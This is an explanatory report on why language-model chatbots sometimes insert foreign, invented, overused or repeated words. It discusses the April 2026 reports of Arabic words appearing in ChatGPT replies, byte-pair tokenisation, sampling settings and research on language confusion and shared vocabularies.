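# Token-level artefacts in language models: why foreign or odd words appear in the output, and how to tell them from a code

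## Tokens, and the kinds of odd word they can produce

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes put a foreign, malformed or strangely chosen word where a common English word belongs. Such a word is an artefact if it results from how engineers built, trained or ran the model and conveys nothing beyond its ordinary meaning. It is part of a message if its choice depended on further information that a receiver could recover from it. The two can look the same, and people have occasionally mistaken an artefact for a code.

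In April 2026 several news outlets reported that ChatGPT was inserting Arabic words into replies to users in the United States who wrote only in English. SANA, the Syrian news agency, reported in *مستخدمون يرصدون إدراج كلمات عربية في محادثات إنكليزية عبر ChatGPT* that users posted screenshots and saw the problem on more than one device. In *Alerta por fallos recurrentes en ChatGPT*, the Uruguayan daily El País quotes a user who had seen it twice on a phone and once on a computer, and who was not in an Arabic-speaking country. El País also reports words in Hebrew, Hindi, Chinese and Russian. When asked about the words, ChatGPT answered that they had "slipped in by mistake". That answer doesn't explain the cause, because ChatGPT generates statements about its own errors the same way it generates any other text.

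This reporting rests on few sources. SANA and El País both relay the New York Post, while *Восстание машин*, in Подмосковье сегодня, relays the Daily Mail, and the tabloids drew on social media posts. None of the three articles gives a count of affected replies or a statement about the cause from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. SANA repeats the popular explanation that a foreign word can be more efficient for the model to process. In a first-hand account, *Code-Switching for Robots* (2026), the linguistics blogger Ace Linguist reports finding Arabic, Korean, Japanese and Chinese in English replies. The blogger could explain only the Japanese, which had sometimes come up earlier in the conversation. In October, Pinheiro (2026) added examples of Chinese gambling expressions in *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT*, but acknowledged that the cases do not establish a common cause. These accounts show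 that foreign words do appear in replies, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how often.

### How a model writes

A language model processes text as tokens. A token is a word, part of a word, or a few bytes of text, and each has a number. OpenAI's help page, which El País quotes, gives the example of the Spanish greeting "Cómo estás", which has ten characters and five tokens. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens it can use. Engineers compile this list before training, and the same list is used for every language the model writes.

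Writing then goes round in a loop:

1. Software splits the text so far (the user's question and whatever the model has already written) into tokens and passes their numbers to the model.
2. The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. These are the next-token probabilities.
3. The software draws one token at random, with those probabilities as the odds. This is sampling.
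4. The new token joins the end of the text, and the loop starts again.

Arabic tokens are therefore in the running at every step of an English reply, usually with a chance close to zero. Operators have three common settings for keeping such long shots out. Temperature, T, changes how steep the odds are. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature (T) below 1 shifts probability towards the more probable tokens, and a T above 1 shifts it towards the less probable ones. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, adds tokens in order of probability, from the highest down, until their probabilities total at least p. Both methods discard the remaining tokens and rescale the probabilities of those they keep to add up to 1.

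Suppose a model writing a recipe has reached "stir in a cup of", and only four tokens have any real chance of coming next: "low" with 70%, "plain" with 20%, "Greek" with 9%, and the Arabic word for "low" with 1%. The Arabic word's probability drops to about 0.02% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to about 6% at a temperature of 2. Top-k with k = 3 removes it, and so does top-p with p = 0.95, because the three English words already total 99%.

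The model draws a new token at every step, so even a one per cent chance of a stray token, or a tenth of that, adds up over a reply. If each token of a 500-token reply had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being a stray, about 39% of replies would contain at least one. The loop doesn't go back to erase a bad draw. The Arabic word becomes part of the text the model continues from, which is why the rest of the sentence can carry on normally.

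Tight sampling settings help to keep out unlikely tokens, but they do little when the wrong token is itself one of the most likely. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) reports tests at a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 0.75, which leaves unlikely tokens hardly any chance of being drawn. Even so, one of the models tested, Mixtral 8x7B, put a stray English word into roughly a quarter of its otherwise correct replies in languages such as Arabic, Hindi and Korean. At those settings, the English word must often have been a leading candidate when it was drawn. The paper also found that high temperatures make the problem worse, so sampling contributes to it but cannot be the whole cause.

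Faults in the software that runs the model can also produce odd words. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT produced gibberish for hours. OpenAI (2024) traced the fault to the step that yields the token numbers. After an update, the low-level programs that carry out the model's arithmetic gave incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics chips, so the model, in OpenAI's words, "chose slightly wrong numbers". Each number identifies a different token, so even a slightly wrong number can produce unrelated text.

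### Four kinds of odd word

It helps to sort odd words by what a reader can see on the page, because the reader seldom has anything else.

A *misplaced* word is a real word of another language with the right meaning. One of the Arabic words of April 2026 appeared in a recipe. According to Подмосковье сегодня, a Reddit user worked out that the word meant "low" and guessed that the recipe should have said low-fat yogurt. With the English word in its place, the recipe reads normally. That is one user's guess about one reply, but researchers have seen the pattern under more controlled conditions. *OLA* (2026), a study of the language in which models answer people who mix two languages, describes replies to Korean-English questions that contained words in Chinese or Cyrillic script, although neither belonged to the conversation. The meaning of the replies stayed consistent. By contrast, Language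 Log's *New AI Pal problems* records a breakdown on Character.AI, a site for chatting with fictional characters, in which "Ohio", "slated" and "Mathematics" turned up among scraps of Turkish, German and Arabic. Translating those scraps into English would not make the text coherent.

An *invented* word belongs to no language. ChatGPT produced many of these in February 2024. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) quotes a reply containing "clickies" and "grasp-turn-tooth", and Mail & Guardian's *‘Haunted’ ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) mentions developers who complained of non-existent words. Some invented words are close to real ones, such as "muchas gracis" for the Spanish "muchas gracias" in a reply quoted by the Daily Dot. Other words only look invented. *OLA* records a Korean reply that awkwardly spells the sound of the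 English word "mindfulness" in Korean letters, where a Korean phrase would have worked.

An *overused* word is an ordinary word that turns up far too often. The best-documented example is "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, while use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The company traced the habit to rewards given in training. One goblin in a metaphor is a matter of taste, so the overuse could be detected only by counting the word across many conversations.

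Word counts need a baseline, though, and human English is changing. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation, screened for unscripted speech. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common in that speech after the chatbot's release. In an experiment with 496 participants, people took up a chatbot's words after a brief chat with it. Comparing a model's vocabulary with human speech from 2026 will therefore show less oddity than comparing it with speech from 2021, because people have since adopted some of the words that models favour.

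A *looping* word or phrase repeats senselessly. In February 2024 ChatGPT recommended a jazz album to one user and then wrote "Happy listening", with a music emoji, more than a dozen times. A similar case involves the Russian word *polupozvonok*, roughly "half-vertebra". According to androidinsider.ru's *Нашли слово, которое ломает ChatGPT на Android* (2026), a user of the social network X asked for a translation and got several screens of nonsense.

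The kind of odd word determines which evidence to look for, but it doesn't identify the cause. Translation will expose a misplaced word, while detecting an overused one requires statistics. A misplaced word can come from an unlucky draw or from a model that gave the foreign word the highest probability, and the single hardware-related fault of February 2024 produced invented words, loops and mixed languages all at once.

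### Language confusion and code-switching

Marchisio and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, use the term "language confusion" for a model's failure to write consistently in the language the user wants or the context makes appropriate. A model may answer an Arabic question entirely in English, switch languages for some lines of the reply, or insert single words and phrases from another language. The reports of April 2026 concern single words. The Cohere paper illustrates this kind of error in its own text, where it describes the result as a jarring user 经验 (Chinese for "experience").

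Marchisio and colleagues chose the term to distinguish the error from code-switching, the natural alternation of languages among bilingual people. People code-switch for a reason, such as to quote somebody, to use a word that has no good equivalent, or to mark a shift in tone. Ace Linguist applies "code-switching" to chatbots only as a joke, because an Arabic adjective in an English recipe serves no such purpose.

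Other papers use the word less carefully. *SASFT* (2025), which presents a training method to reduce the error, calls it "unexpected code-switching". *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies "code-switching" to any change of language in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that some models write before their answer. A high rate of code-switching in a paper may or may not therefore mean a high rate of errors.

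Some of the language switching in models is useful. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that models often switch languages in their reasoning to quote part of the question in its original language, or to translate it into a language with more training text. *The Impact of Language Mixing* describes Chinese reasoning that switches to English for technical terms or for a stock formula such as "Final answer". These switches shouldn't all be counted as confusion, but they don't show that every stray word serves a purpose.

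The workable criterion is the one in the Cohere definition, which depends only on the user and the context. An Arabic phrase in an English reply is fine if the user asked what the phrase means, but it is an error if the user asked about yogurt, whatever happened inside the model. The criterion is harder to apply automatically. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) describes a filter that acts on the output as the model writes. In standard models, it cut language confusion by a factor of about ten. It also made legitimate switching less frequent, although the models could still switch.

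### Latin words and Latin script

Latin is a language, and Latin script is the alphabet people use to write it, as well as English, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. The two are almost unrelated for the purposes of this report, but they are easy to confuse because laboratory reports often count "non-Latin script".

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) presents GPT-5.3-Codex as a model for long-running programming tasks. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that 0.55% of the tokens in the model's reasoning were in non-Latin script, about 34 times the 0.016% found for GPT-5. thezvi's newsletter post *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* cites these figures as evidence that the model often includes non-English words. The count covers scripts such as Chinese, Cyrillic and Arabic, but leaves out foreign words written in the Latin alphabet, such as Spanish or Latin ones.

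The standard detectors also tend to miss Latin words in English replies. For languages that use the Latin alphabet, the word-level check of Marchisio and colleagues flags only characters from outside that alphabet. Their second check runs a language identifier over whole lines, and one Latin word in a long English line would be unlikely to change the result. *SASFT* restricts its detection to Chinese, Russian and Korean because software cannot tell English from French by script. A low count of foreign words from these tools therefore does not show that Latin words are rare in English replies.

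No published study appears to measure how often Latin words replace common English ones in the output of language models. The closest reported case is again the garbled replies of February 2024. Popular Science reported that they wandered between "Spanish and Latin", and Thred described a mix of Spanish, English and Latin words. But the replies quoted in Popular Science's text contain Spanish and no Latin, and the one in the Daily Dot contains Spanish and French ("como l'eau"). The journalists may have seen Latin in other screenshots, or they may have used the word loosely for anything that looked like a Romance language.

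Anyone running such a study would first have to decide which words count as foreign. English has absorbed a good deal of Latin, so "quid pro quo" in a reply about politics is English usage. *Are Language Models Borrowing-Blind?* (2025) defines a loanword as one that has adapted to the grammar and sounds of its new language, and treats "really" in a Northern Kurdish sentence as a switch into English. The language models in that study often failed to tell loanwords from switches. A similar problem arises with training data. ISAW's *Research Recap*, from an institute for the ancient world at New York University, considers how much of the 499 billion tokens of training text for GPT-3, an early model behind ChatGPT, could be Latin. It separates the occasional "carpe diem" from the continuous prose that a model would need in order to learn the language. The total is public, but the institute had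 to estimate the Latin share.

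## How one vocabulary comes to serve many languages

Engineers build a model's vocabulary mostly by counting. They take a large sample of text, usually in many languages and with some computer code, and run a program that looks for recurring strings of characters. The program has no dictionary and ignores which language a string came from. If "est" appears often enough, it becomes one token, whether it was the end of an English word or the Latin word for "is".

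The usual method is byte-pair encoding (BPE), originally a way of compressing files. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation systems of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words, which left out names and unusual compounds. With BPE, a system could build words that were not in its training data from smaller pieces in its vocabulary.

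### Merging, step by step

1. The program splits every word in the sample into single characters. These characters are the starting vocabulary.
2. It counts each pair of neighbouring pieces, giving a word that occurs ten times ten times the weight. It ignores pairs that straddle two words.
3. It joins the most frequent pair into a new piece wherever that pair occurs, and adds the piece to the vocabulary.
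4. It goes back to step 2, and stops when the vocabulary reaches a size that the engineers chose in advance.

A constructed sample of 25 words contains the English words "interest" 4 times and "best" 3 times, the Latin words "inter" ("between") 3 times and "est" 5 times, and "in", a word in both languages, 10 times. The pair i+n occurs in "in", "interest" and "inter", which makes 10 + 4 + 3 = 17, more than any other pair, so the program merges it first. The pairs e+s and s+t then tie at 12. The program needs a rule for ties, but either choice leads to "est" at the next merge.

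| Merge | Pair | Count | New piece | Pieces needed to write all 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 94 |
| 1 | i + n | 17 | in | 77 |
| 2 | e + s | 12 | es | 65 |
| 3 | es + t | 12 | est | 53 |
| 4 to 6 | "in" joins up with t, e and r | 7 each time | inter | 32 |
| 7 | inter + est | 4 | interest | 28 |
| 8 | b + est | 3 | best | 25 |

After three merges, "in" and "est" are tokens used in both languages. English "interest" is in+t+e+r+est, "best" is b+est, and Latin "est" is a single token. The program can also split words that were not in the sample, such as "rest", which becomes r+est.

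Once "interest" and "best" have their own tokens in the later rows, no English word in this sample uses "est" any more, and only "in" still serves both languages. In real text, rarer words with that ending would still use it. How much two languages share therefore depends partly on where the merging stops. The piece "es" stays in the vocabulary although no word in the sample needs it any more. Sennrich and colleagues give the example of "safeguar", which always merges into "safeguard". Leftovers like these are one source of tokens that rarely appear in training.

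The same paper compared separate vocabularies for two languages with one vocabulary learned on both together. Separate vocabularies make it more certain that the model has seen each piece in the right language, while a joint vocabulary splits a name the same way in both. English and Russian use different alphabets, so the researchers had to convert the Russian into Latin letters before learning the merges. BPE builds pieces from spelling, not meaning, so an English word and its Arabic translation share no pieces because they have no letters in common.

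Languages that use the same letters share some tokens without anyone arranging it. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of languages and varied how much vocabulary the two had in common. Models with some overlap did better than models with none on tests of transfer from one language to the other, which gives engineers a reason not to remove the overlap.

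### The space in front of a word

The example leaves out spaces. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, usually attaches a space to the word that follows it. The Latin word in running text is "␣est", where ␣ stands for the space, while the ending of "interest" is plain "est".

Suppose the 25 words each have a space in front. "␣in" now has the highest count, 17, and is still used in "in", "interest" and "inter". The token "est" forms as before, with a count of 12. But some merges later, ␣+est becomes the most frequent pair left, with a count of 5, and the Latin word gets its own token, which no English word in the sample uses. Sennrich and colleagues marked the end of a word instead. Latin "est" and the ending of "interest" are then the same token, while the word "in" no longer shares a token with the "in" of "interest". So whether English and Latin share "est" can depend on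 which end of a word is marked.

The convention also creates separate tokens for the same word within one language. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (Land and Meister, 2026) reports that, in GPT-4's vocabulary, "to be or not to be" contains two different tokens for "to", because the first has no space before it. Capital letters add more forms. The paper examines 3,784 common English words that this vocabulary stores whole and finds an average of 4.2 forms for each. Another 5,178 words are a single token in one form but two or more tokens in the other.

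This duplication seems to harm models only slightly. Land and Meister replaced the leading space with a separate marker for word boundaries, so that a whole word looks the same wherever it appears, and trained small language models on the result. The English and Russian models predicted text less than 2% better, and the Korean ones showed no reliable change. The idea came from reverse-engineering the tokeniser of Anthropic's Claude models, so the leading-space rule is common but not universal.

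### Pieces smaller than a character

Starting from characters works for English, which needs only a few dozen. But Cook (2025), in *The difference between tokens and words*, points out that Unicode, the standard catalogue of the world's characters, lists 154,998. The vocabulary he examined has only 100,256 tokens, too few to give every character its own.

Starting from bytes solves this problem. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and it has only 256 possible values. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and most Chinese characters three. The program begins with the 256 single bytes and merges frequent neighbours as before. It merges the bytes of common characters early, but may never fully merge those of rare ones. With bytes as the fallback, a model can write any text, but a token may end partway through a character.

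Tokenisers often split a single Chinese character into several tokens. Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, ran 4,895 characters through three tokenisers. GPT-4's split 89% of them into more than one token, Llama 3's split 64% and GPT-4o's split 57%. The characters for "tea" and "stem" begin with the same two bytes, and GPT-4's tokeniser encodes each character as one token for those two bytes and another for its final byte. GPT-4o's has a single token for "tea" but still splits "stem".

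In Arabic, such a fragment can mean very little. Haslett and Cai (2025), in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, describe a GPT-4 token made of a space and the first half of an Arabic letter. Two words can share this token without having any letter in common, and 63% of the 36,337 Arabic words in their sample begin with that half-letter. The three-letter word for "corn" took four tokens in GPT-4 and two in GPT-4o. Software can't display half a letter, so it shows an empty square or a question mark instead, and a stray square in a model's output may just be a character that the model failed to finish.

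### What unrelated words have in common

Latin-script languages share whole strings of letters, often by accident. Haslett and Cai note that English "clamped" and "clapped" share the token "cl" in GPT-4. The French words for "duck" and "rabbit", "canard" and "lapin", split into can+ard and lap+in, so they begin with the tokens for English "can" and "lap". The GPT tokenisers split "encodings" into enc+odings, although OpenAI suggests on the page for its published tokeniser that the singular, "encoding", will often split sensibly into "encod" and "ing".

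Haslett and Cai first tested whether tokens carry useful information about a word's meaning. In each of 41 languages, they paired words that share a token (such as "baton" and "bathe") and measured how similar the contexts are in which the two words normally appear. They compared these with pairs that share a string of the same length but not a token ("baton" and "glutton") and with random pairs. On average, the pairs that share a token were closest in meaning. With GPT-4's tokens, though, the advantage over strings of equal length held only in languages written in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet. Because both words in a pair came from the same language, the study can't show whether the "can" in "canard" carries any of the English word's meaning.

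Haslett then asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 to rate how similar two Chinese characters are in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. When both characters began with the same token, the rating rose by about 0.6 of a point for GPT-4, 0.3 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for Llama 3. These figures control for how similar the characters really are and for whether they share a semantic radical, the part of a character that hints at its meaning.

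In another experiment, with twelve European languages, the models had to pick the odd one out of five words. For example, "fermenting", "professing", "captioning", "enveloping" and "whimpering" all end in "-ing", but in GPT-4's vocabulary the last token of the first four is "ing" and that of "whimpering" is "pering". Guessing would pick the word with the different last token 20% of the time. GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked it 34% of the time, and Llama 3 26%. When the fifth word actually had a different ending, the two GPT models picked it more than 90% of the time.

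The effect is real but modest, and Haslett tested words on their own. He expects it to be weaker when a word appears in a sentence, since context supplies most of what a model needs to work out the word's meaning. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but OpenAI reused GPT-4o's vocabulary for the GPT-5 family.

### Unequal shares

A vocabulary has a fixed number of entries, and frequent strings fill them. Text in a language with few entries breaks into more tokens. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) measured the difference on professional translations of 1,997 English news sentences. He divided the number of tokens in each translation by the number in the English original, so a value of 1.5 means the translation has 50% more tokens.

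| Language | OpenAI's o200k | Lowest of the tokenisers tested | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.58 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.30 | 1.73 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 4.56 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

English does not always take the fewest tokens. In the Chinese row, the tokeniser of the Chinese company DeepSeek needs 5% fewer tokens for Chinese than for English. In the Arabic row, Arabic news takes 43% more tokens than English with o200k, which counts against the popular explanation that ChatGPT slips into Arabic because a foreign word is more efficient to process. A particular Arabic word could still take fewer tokens than its English counterpart.

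Serval also built small tokenisers from English and French parliamentary text, changing only the proportions. With no French in the sample, French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English. When French made up a quarter of the sample, the ratio fell to 1.17. Adding more French helped little and made the tokenisation of English worse. A modest share of the sample is enough to get most of a language's common words into the vocabulary. *TokEval* (2026), a toolkit for comparing tokenisers, includes a fairness score because languages with little text and scripts other than Latin tend to fare worse.

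### Where Latin stands

Very little Latin text is available for building a shared vocabulary. *LAMB* (McCarthy, 2026), a paper on a language model built for Latin, describes new Latin as a negligible part of what people publish online. Much of the older material consists of faulty scans, and web pages add *Lorem ipsum*, the garbled Latin that designers use as filler. McCarthy removed the filler, but the text used to build a general tokeniser may well include it.

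Latin shares words with related languages and with languages that have borrowed from it. Three of the 15 most frequent tokens in McCarthy's Latin text are whole words: "et", "in" and "est". "Et" and "est" are also common French words with the same meanings, and "in" is a common English word. A general vocabulary would almost certainly include all three as whole tokens even if its builders had collected no Latin text. The token "␣est" would then be in the vocabulary mainly because of French.

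Other Latin words, such as "versus", "corpus", "femur" and "sapiens", are still used in law, medicine and biology, and have a fair chance of being whole tokens. Parts of Latin words are still used too. *How Important Is Tokenization in French Medical Masked Language Models? (2024)* notes that medical terms are built from Greek and Latin parts. Eleven more of McCarthy's 15 are word endings or single vowels, including "-um" and "-us", which English also has in "museum" and "virus". However, his tokeniser was designed to respect Latin word structure, so ordinary BPE might split words in different places.

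A model has to build an inflected Latin form from several tokens if no modern language has borrowed it. "Interrogavissent" ("they had asked", in the subjunctive) might be split as inter+rog+av+issent. That split is only illustrative, and no published study appears to list which Latin words a GPT-type vocabulary holds whole. McCarthy's totals give a rough idea of how many extra tokens a poorly fitting vocabulary produces. His collection came to 23.9 billion tokens with a standard BERT tokeniser, and the training set he made from it came to 14.1 billion with a Latin one. The training set had about 9% fewer text samples, which explains part of the drop, but most of it must come from the tokeniser.

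## What a shared token can and cannot do to word choice

Stray foreign words are often explained by the fact that English and other languages use some of the same tokens, but this overlap cannot produce them by itself. A shared token is a single vocabulary entry that prints the same letters in every language that uses it. If a model draws "␣in", the reader sees an ordinary English word, even if the model was about to switch to Latin. The reader notices a foreign word only when the model draws a token that doesn't belong in the English sentence. "␣and" and "␣et" mean the same thing but are different tokens, so token sharing alone cannot explain why a model prints one instead of the other.

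Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested the extreme case, in which Arabic and English used the same tokens. They used a dictionary to replace the words of their Arabic training text with English ones, keeping the Arabic word order. Software could turn the model's output back into Arabic script, but the model could not mark which language it was writing. Someone had to choose the output language in advance, and the model could not produce text that mixed the two. A visibly foreign word therefore depends on tokens that the two languages do not share.

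### Two indirect routes

A shared token could still make a foreign word more likely, for example when the token begins both an English word and a foreign phrase. Suppose a vocabulary splits "interlocutor" into ␣inter+loc+utor. Once the model has written "␣inter", it could finish the word with "loc" and "utor", or it could continue with "␣alia", which would give the Latin phrase "inter alia" ("among other things").

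*OLA* describes replies in which a word began in one language and continued in tokens from another, while the pronunciation carried on unbroken. The intruding languages were random, whereas a shared opening token should have led to languages that use it.

A shared token can rarely turn a common English word into a foreign one. Most common words are single tokens, such as "␣and" or "␣low", so the word is complete as soon as the model draws it. When a word is split into several tokens, a wrong continuation will rarely keep the meaning, as when "interlocutor" becomes "inter alia". The meaning survives mainly when two languages have related words for the same thing, such as English "gastroenterology" and Spanish "gastroenterología", which might differ only in their last token. If shared tokens were the main cause of stray words, those words would tend to be long, technical and almost English.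 The words that users reported in April 2026 were in other scripts, which cannot continue an English word.

A shared token can also affect word choice through context. A token that appears in several languages in the training data is weak evidence of which language the text is in, so a foreign word may be slightly more likely to follow it. This could happen even between languages with different scripts. Kallini and colleagues found that when English shares a token with Chinese or Arabic and the meaning matches, the token is often an English word used in a Chinese or Arabic sentence. A model trained on Chinese text that often includes "WiFi" has learned that Chinese can follow it.

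A model predicts from all the text so far, so two hundred words of English are a much better clue to the language of the next word than a single shared word such as "WiFi". In *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Dutch and English, then compared how the models represented the text leading up to words that both languages spell alike. The representations of the Dutch and English text were clearly separate, whether or not the two languages shared tokens.

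The best evidence that sharing tokens between languages can make a model more likely to use the wrong language comes from machine translation. In *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained a model to translate between English and ten other languages. They then tested it on translating directly among those ten, which it had not been trained to do. A tag at the start of each input specified the target language, but 29% of the translations were in the wrong language, usually English.

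The researchers next gave each language its own copy of every shared token on the output side, so that German "in" and English "in" had different numbers. The error rate fell to 5%. Adding only 10,000 language-specific tokens, for the most heavily shared strings, gave a rate of 8%. The researchers suggest that a model trained with shared tokens often produces output that could belong to several languages, and so learns only a loose connection between the tag and what it writes.

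Chen and colleagues also measured how differently two languages use the vocabulary:

D(A‖B) = Σₓ A(x) log(A(x)/B(x))

A(x) is token x's share of the text in language A, and B(x) is its share in language B. The model wrote in the wrong language more often when this difference between the source and target languages was smaller (average correlation −0.77).

In the same experiment, separating the vocabularies on the input side as well pushed the error rate up to 84%, so sharing had been helping there. The version that needed fewer resources cut errors in translations into Hindi from 25% to under 2%. No other language in the experiment uses the Hindi script, so removing ambiguous words can hardly explain that drop. The separate tokens seem to have strengthened the language signal throughout the model.

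These errors were also whole sentences in the wrong language, from a model doing a task it had never been trained on. A chatbot answering an English question has far more than a tag to indicate which language to use. The experiment makes the context route plausible, but it doesn't show that shared tokens cause single foreign words to appear in otherwise sound replies.

### "And" and "et"

Even a small probability can produce a slip. In a constructed example, an English reply has reached the word "salt", and the model gives "␣and" a probability of 0.97, "␣et" 0.002, and all other tokens the remaining 0.028.

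| Setting | Chance of "et" at this position |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 2 in 1,000 |
| Temperature 0.5, no cut-off | about 4 in 1,000,000 |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 40 | about 2 in 1,000 |
| Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.95 | none |

A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which lowers the probability of "␣et" from 0.002 to about 0.000004. Top-p with p = 0.95 keeps only "␣and", which has a probability of 0.97. Top-k with k = 40 does almost nothing, because "␣et" is always in the top 40. At most 14 tokens can rank above it, since the remaining probability of 0.028 leaves room for only 13 besides "␣and".

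This calculation doesn't depend on whether the token is shared. Sharing may have raised or lowered the 0.002 probability during training, but an Arabic word with the same probability would appear just as often.

Suppose the model does draw "␣et". It now predicts the next token from text that reads "salt et". The French word "poivre" ("pepper") had almost no chance before, but now its probability might be 0.3, because French often follows "et" in the training text. The probability of "␣pepper" might be 0.6, because the rest of the reply is English. A top-p of 0.95 would have blocked "␣et", but it would allow "poivre".

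How much foreign text appears depends on how readily the model returns to English. In a simplified model, let *a* be the chance of slipping into a foreign language at each English token and *b* the chance of returning to English after each foreign one. A foreign stretch then lasts 1/*b* tokens on average, and the long-run share of foreign tokens is *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 0.002 and *b* = 0.7, a stretch averages 1.4 tokens and the foreign share is about 0.3%. If *b* falls to 0.05, a stretch averages 20 tokens and the share rises to nearly 4%. The isolated words that users reported in April 2026 are consistent with a high *b*.

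In this example, cutting off the unlikely tokens solves the problem because the right word is far ahead, but that isn't always the case. *Language Confusion Gate* examines confusion points in Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These are positions where a token of another language is still a candidate after top-k and top-p filtering. At 57% of them, the wrong-language token was the most probable candidate. Lowering the temperature then makes the error more likely. If the wrong token has a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 raises the wrong one to 0.69. A token in the right language was nearly always among the top three, so the model had a suitable word available but ranked it too low. The researchers used text chosen to provoke such errors, so the 57% doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary replies.

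### Do foreign words save space?

The explanation SANA repeated, that a foreign word can be more efficient for the model, has a similar weakness. The sampling formula has no term for length. In basic training, the model learns to give a high probability to whichever token came next in the text, with no reward for finishing sooner. Common English words such as "and" and "low" also take only one token each, and no Arabic or Latin word can take fewer.

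A subtler argument is that a word's length in tokens matters once operators sharpen or cut the probabilities. Suppose a model is about to name cumin, ginger, saffron or sumac, each with a 25% chance. The vocabulary stores "cumin" and "ginger" whole but splits the other two into "s" + "affron" and "s" + "umac". The first token is then "cumin" (25%), "ginger" (25%) or "s" (50%).

At temperature 1 the split makes no difference, and each spice still appears a quarter of the time. At 0.5 the squares are 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.25, so "s" rises to 67%. Saffron and sumac then appear 33% of the time each, and cumin and ginger 17% each. Top-k with k = 1 would exclude cumin and ginger. The split words gain because the software squares their combined probability, and (p + q)² is always larger than p² + q².

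Such settings favour a token only if it begins several words that the tokeniser splits, so short tokens do not benefit in general. A model normally learns from text that the tokeniser splits in one fixed way. If "␣cat" is a token, the training text hardly ever contains "␣c" followed by "at", so "␣c" does not collect the probability of every word that starts with *c*.

The effect thus favours words that the vocabulary stores badly, contrary to the popular explanation. It could conceivably help Arabic, because the half-letter token that Haslett and Cai describe can begin many different Arabic words. If ten of those words each had a 0.1% chance of coming next, the token would have a 1% chance, and might stay above a cut-off that would have removed each word on its own. Nobody appears to have tested this conjecture.

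Later training can create a preference for brevity. Suppose developers train a model to maximise the quality score of its answer minus λ*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens and λ is the penalty per token. Each token saved then adds λ to the reward, whatever the language. Such training could favour a compact foreign term over an English phrase of several tokens, as long as the foreign term doesn't lower the quality score. It would still give the model no reason to replace "low", which is already a single token.

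### Experiments on vocabulary overlap

Researchers can test what sharing tokens does, beyond its small effect on word choice, by removing the sharing without changing how the text splits. They add a large number, such as 100,000, to every token number in one language, so that token 500 stays 500 in English but becomes 100,500 in Spanish. The two languages then have no tokens in common, but the text is otherwise identical.

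Kallini and colleagues trained 24 small models in this way, four for each of six language pairs. In each group, one model shared all the tokens that the two languages had in common, and another shared none. A third shared only the half whose meanings matched best across the languages, and the fourth shared only the half whose meanings matched worst. The researchers then taught every model to decide whether one English sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the same task in the second language, where guessing would score about 33%.

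| Second language | All shared | Best-matching half | Worst-matching half | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

Without shared tokens, the models could barely apply what they had learned in English to the second language. Sharing tokens did not visibly harm their English, as scores stayed between about 75% and 79% in every setting. Matching meanings mattered most for Arabic, where sharing the half of the tokens whose meanings matched worst gave much less of the benefit.

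Two languages differ in many ways besides their tokens, so Gaber and colleagues went further and trained a model on two copies of English with different token numbers. They planted 2,048 invented facts in the training text and controlled how often each one appeared in each copy. They then fitted

accuracy in copy A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of times a fact appeared in each copy. The ratio β_B/β_A shows how much an appearance in the other copy is worth compared with one in the same copy. It came out at −2.6%, which is effectively zero, and a much larger model did no better. The model had in effect learned English twice.

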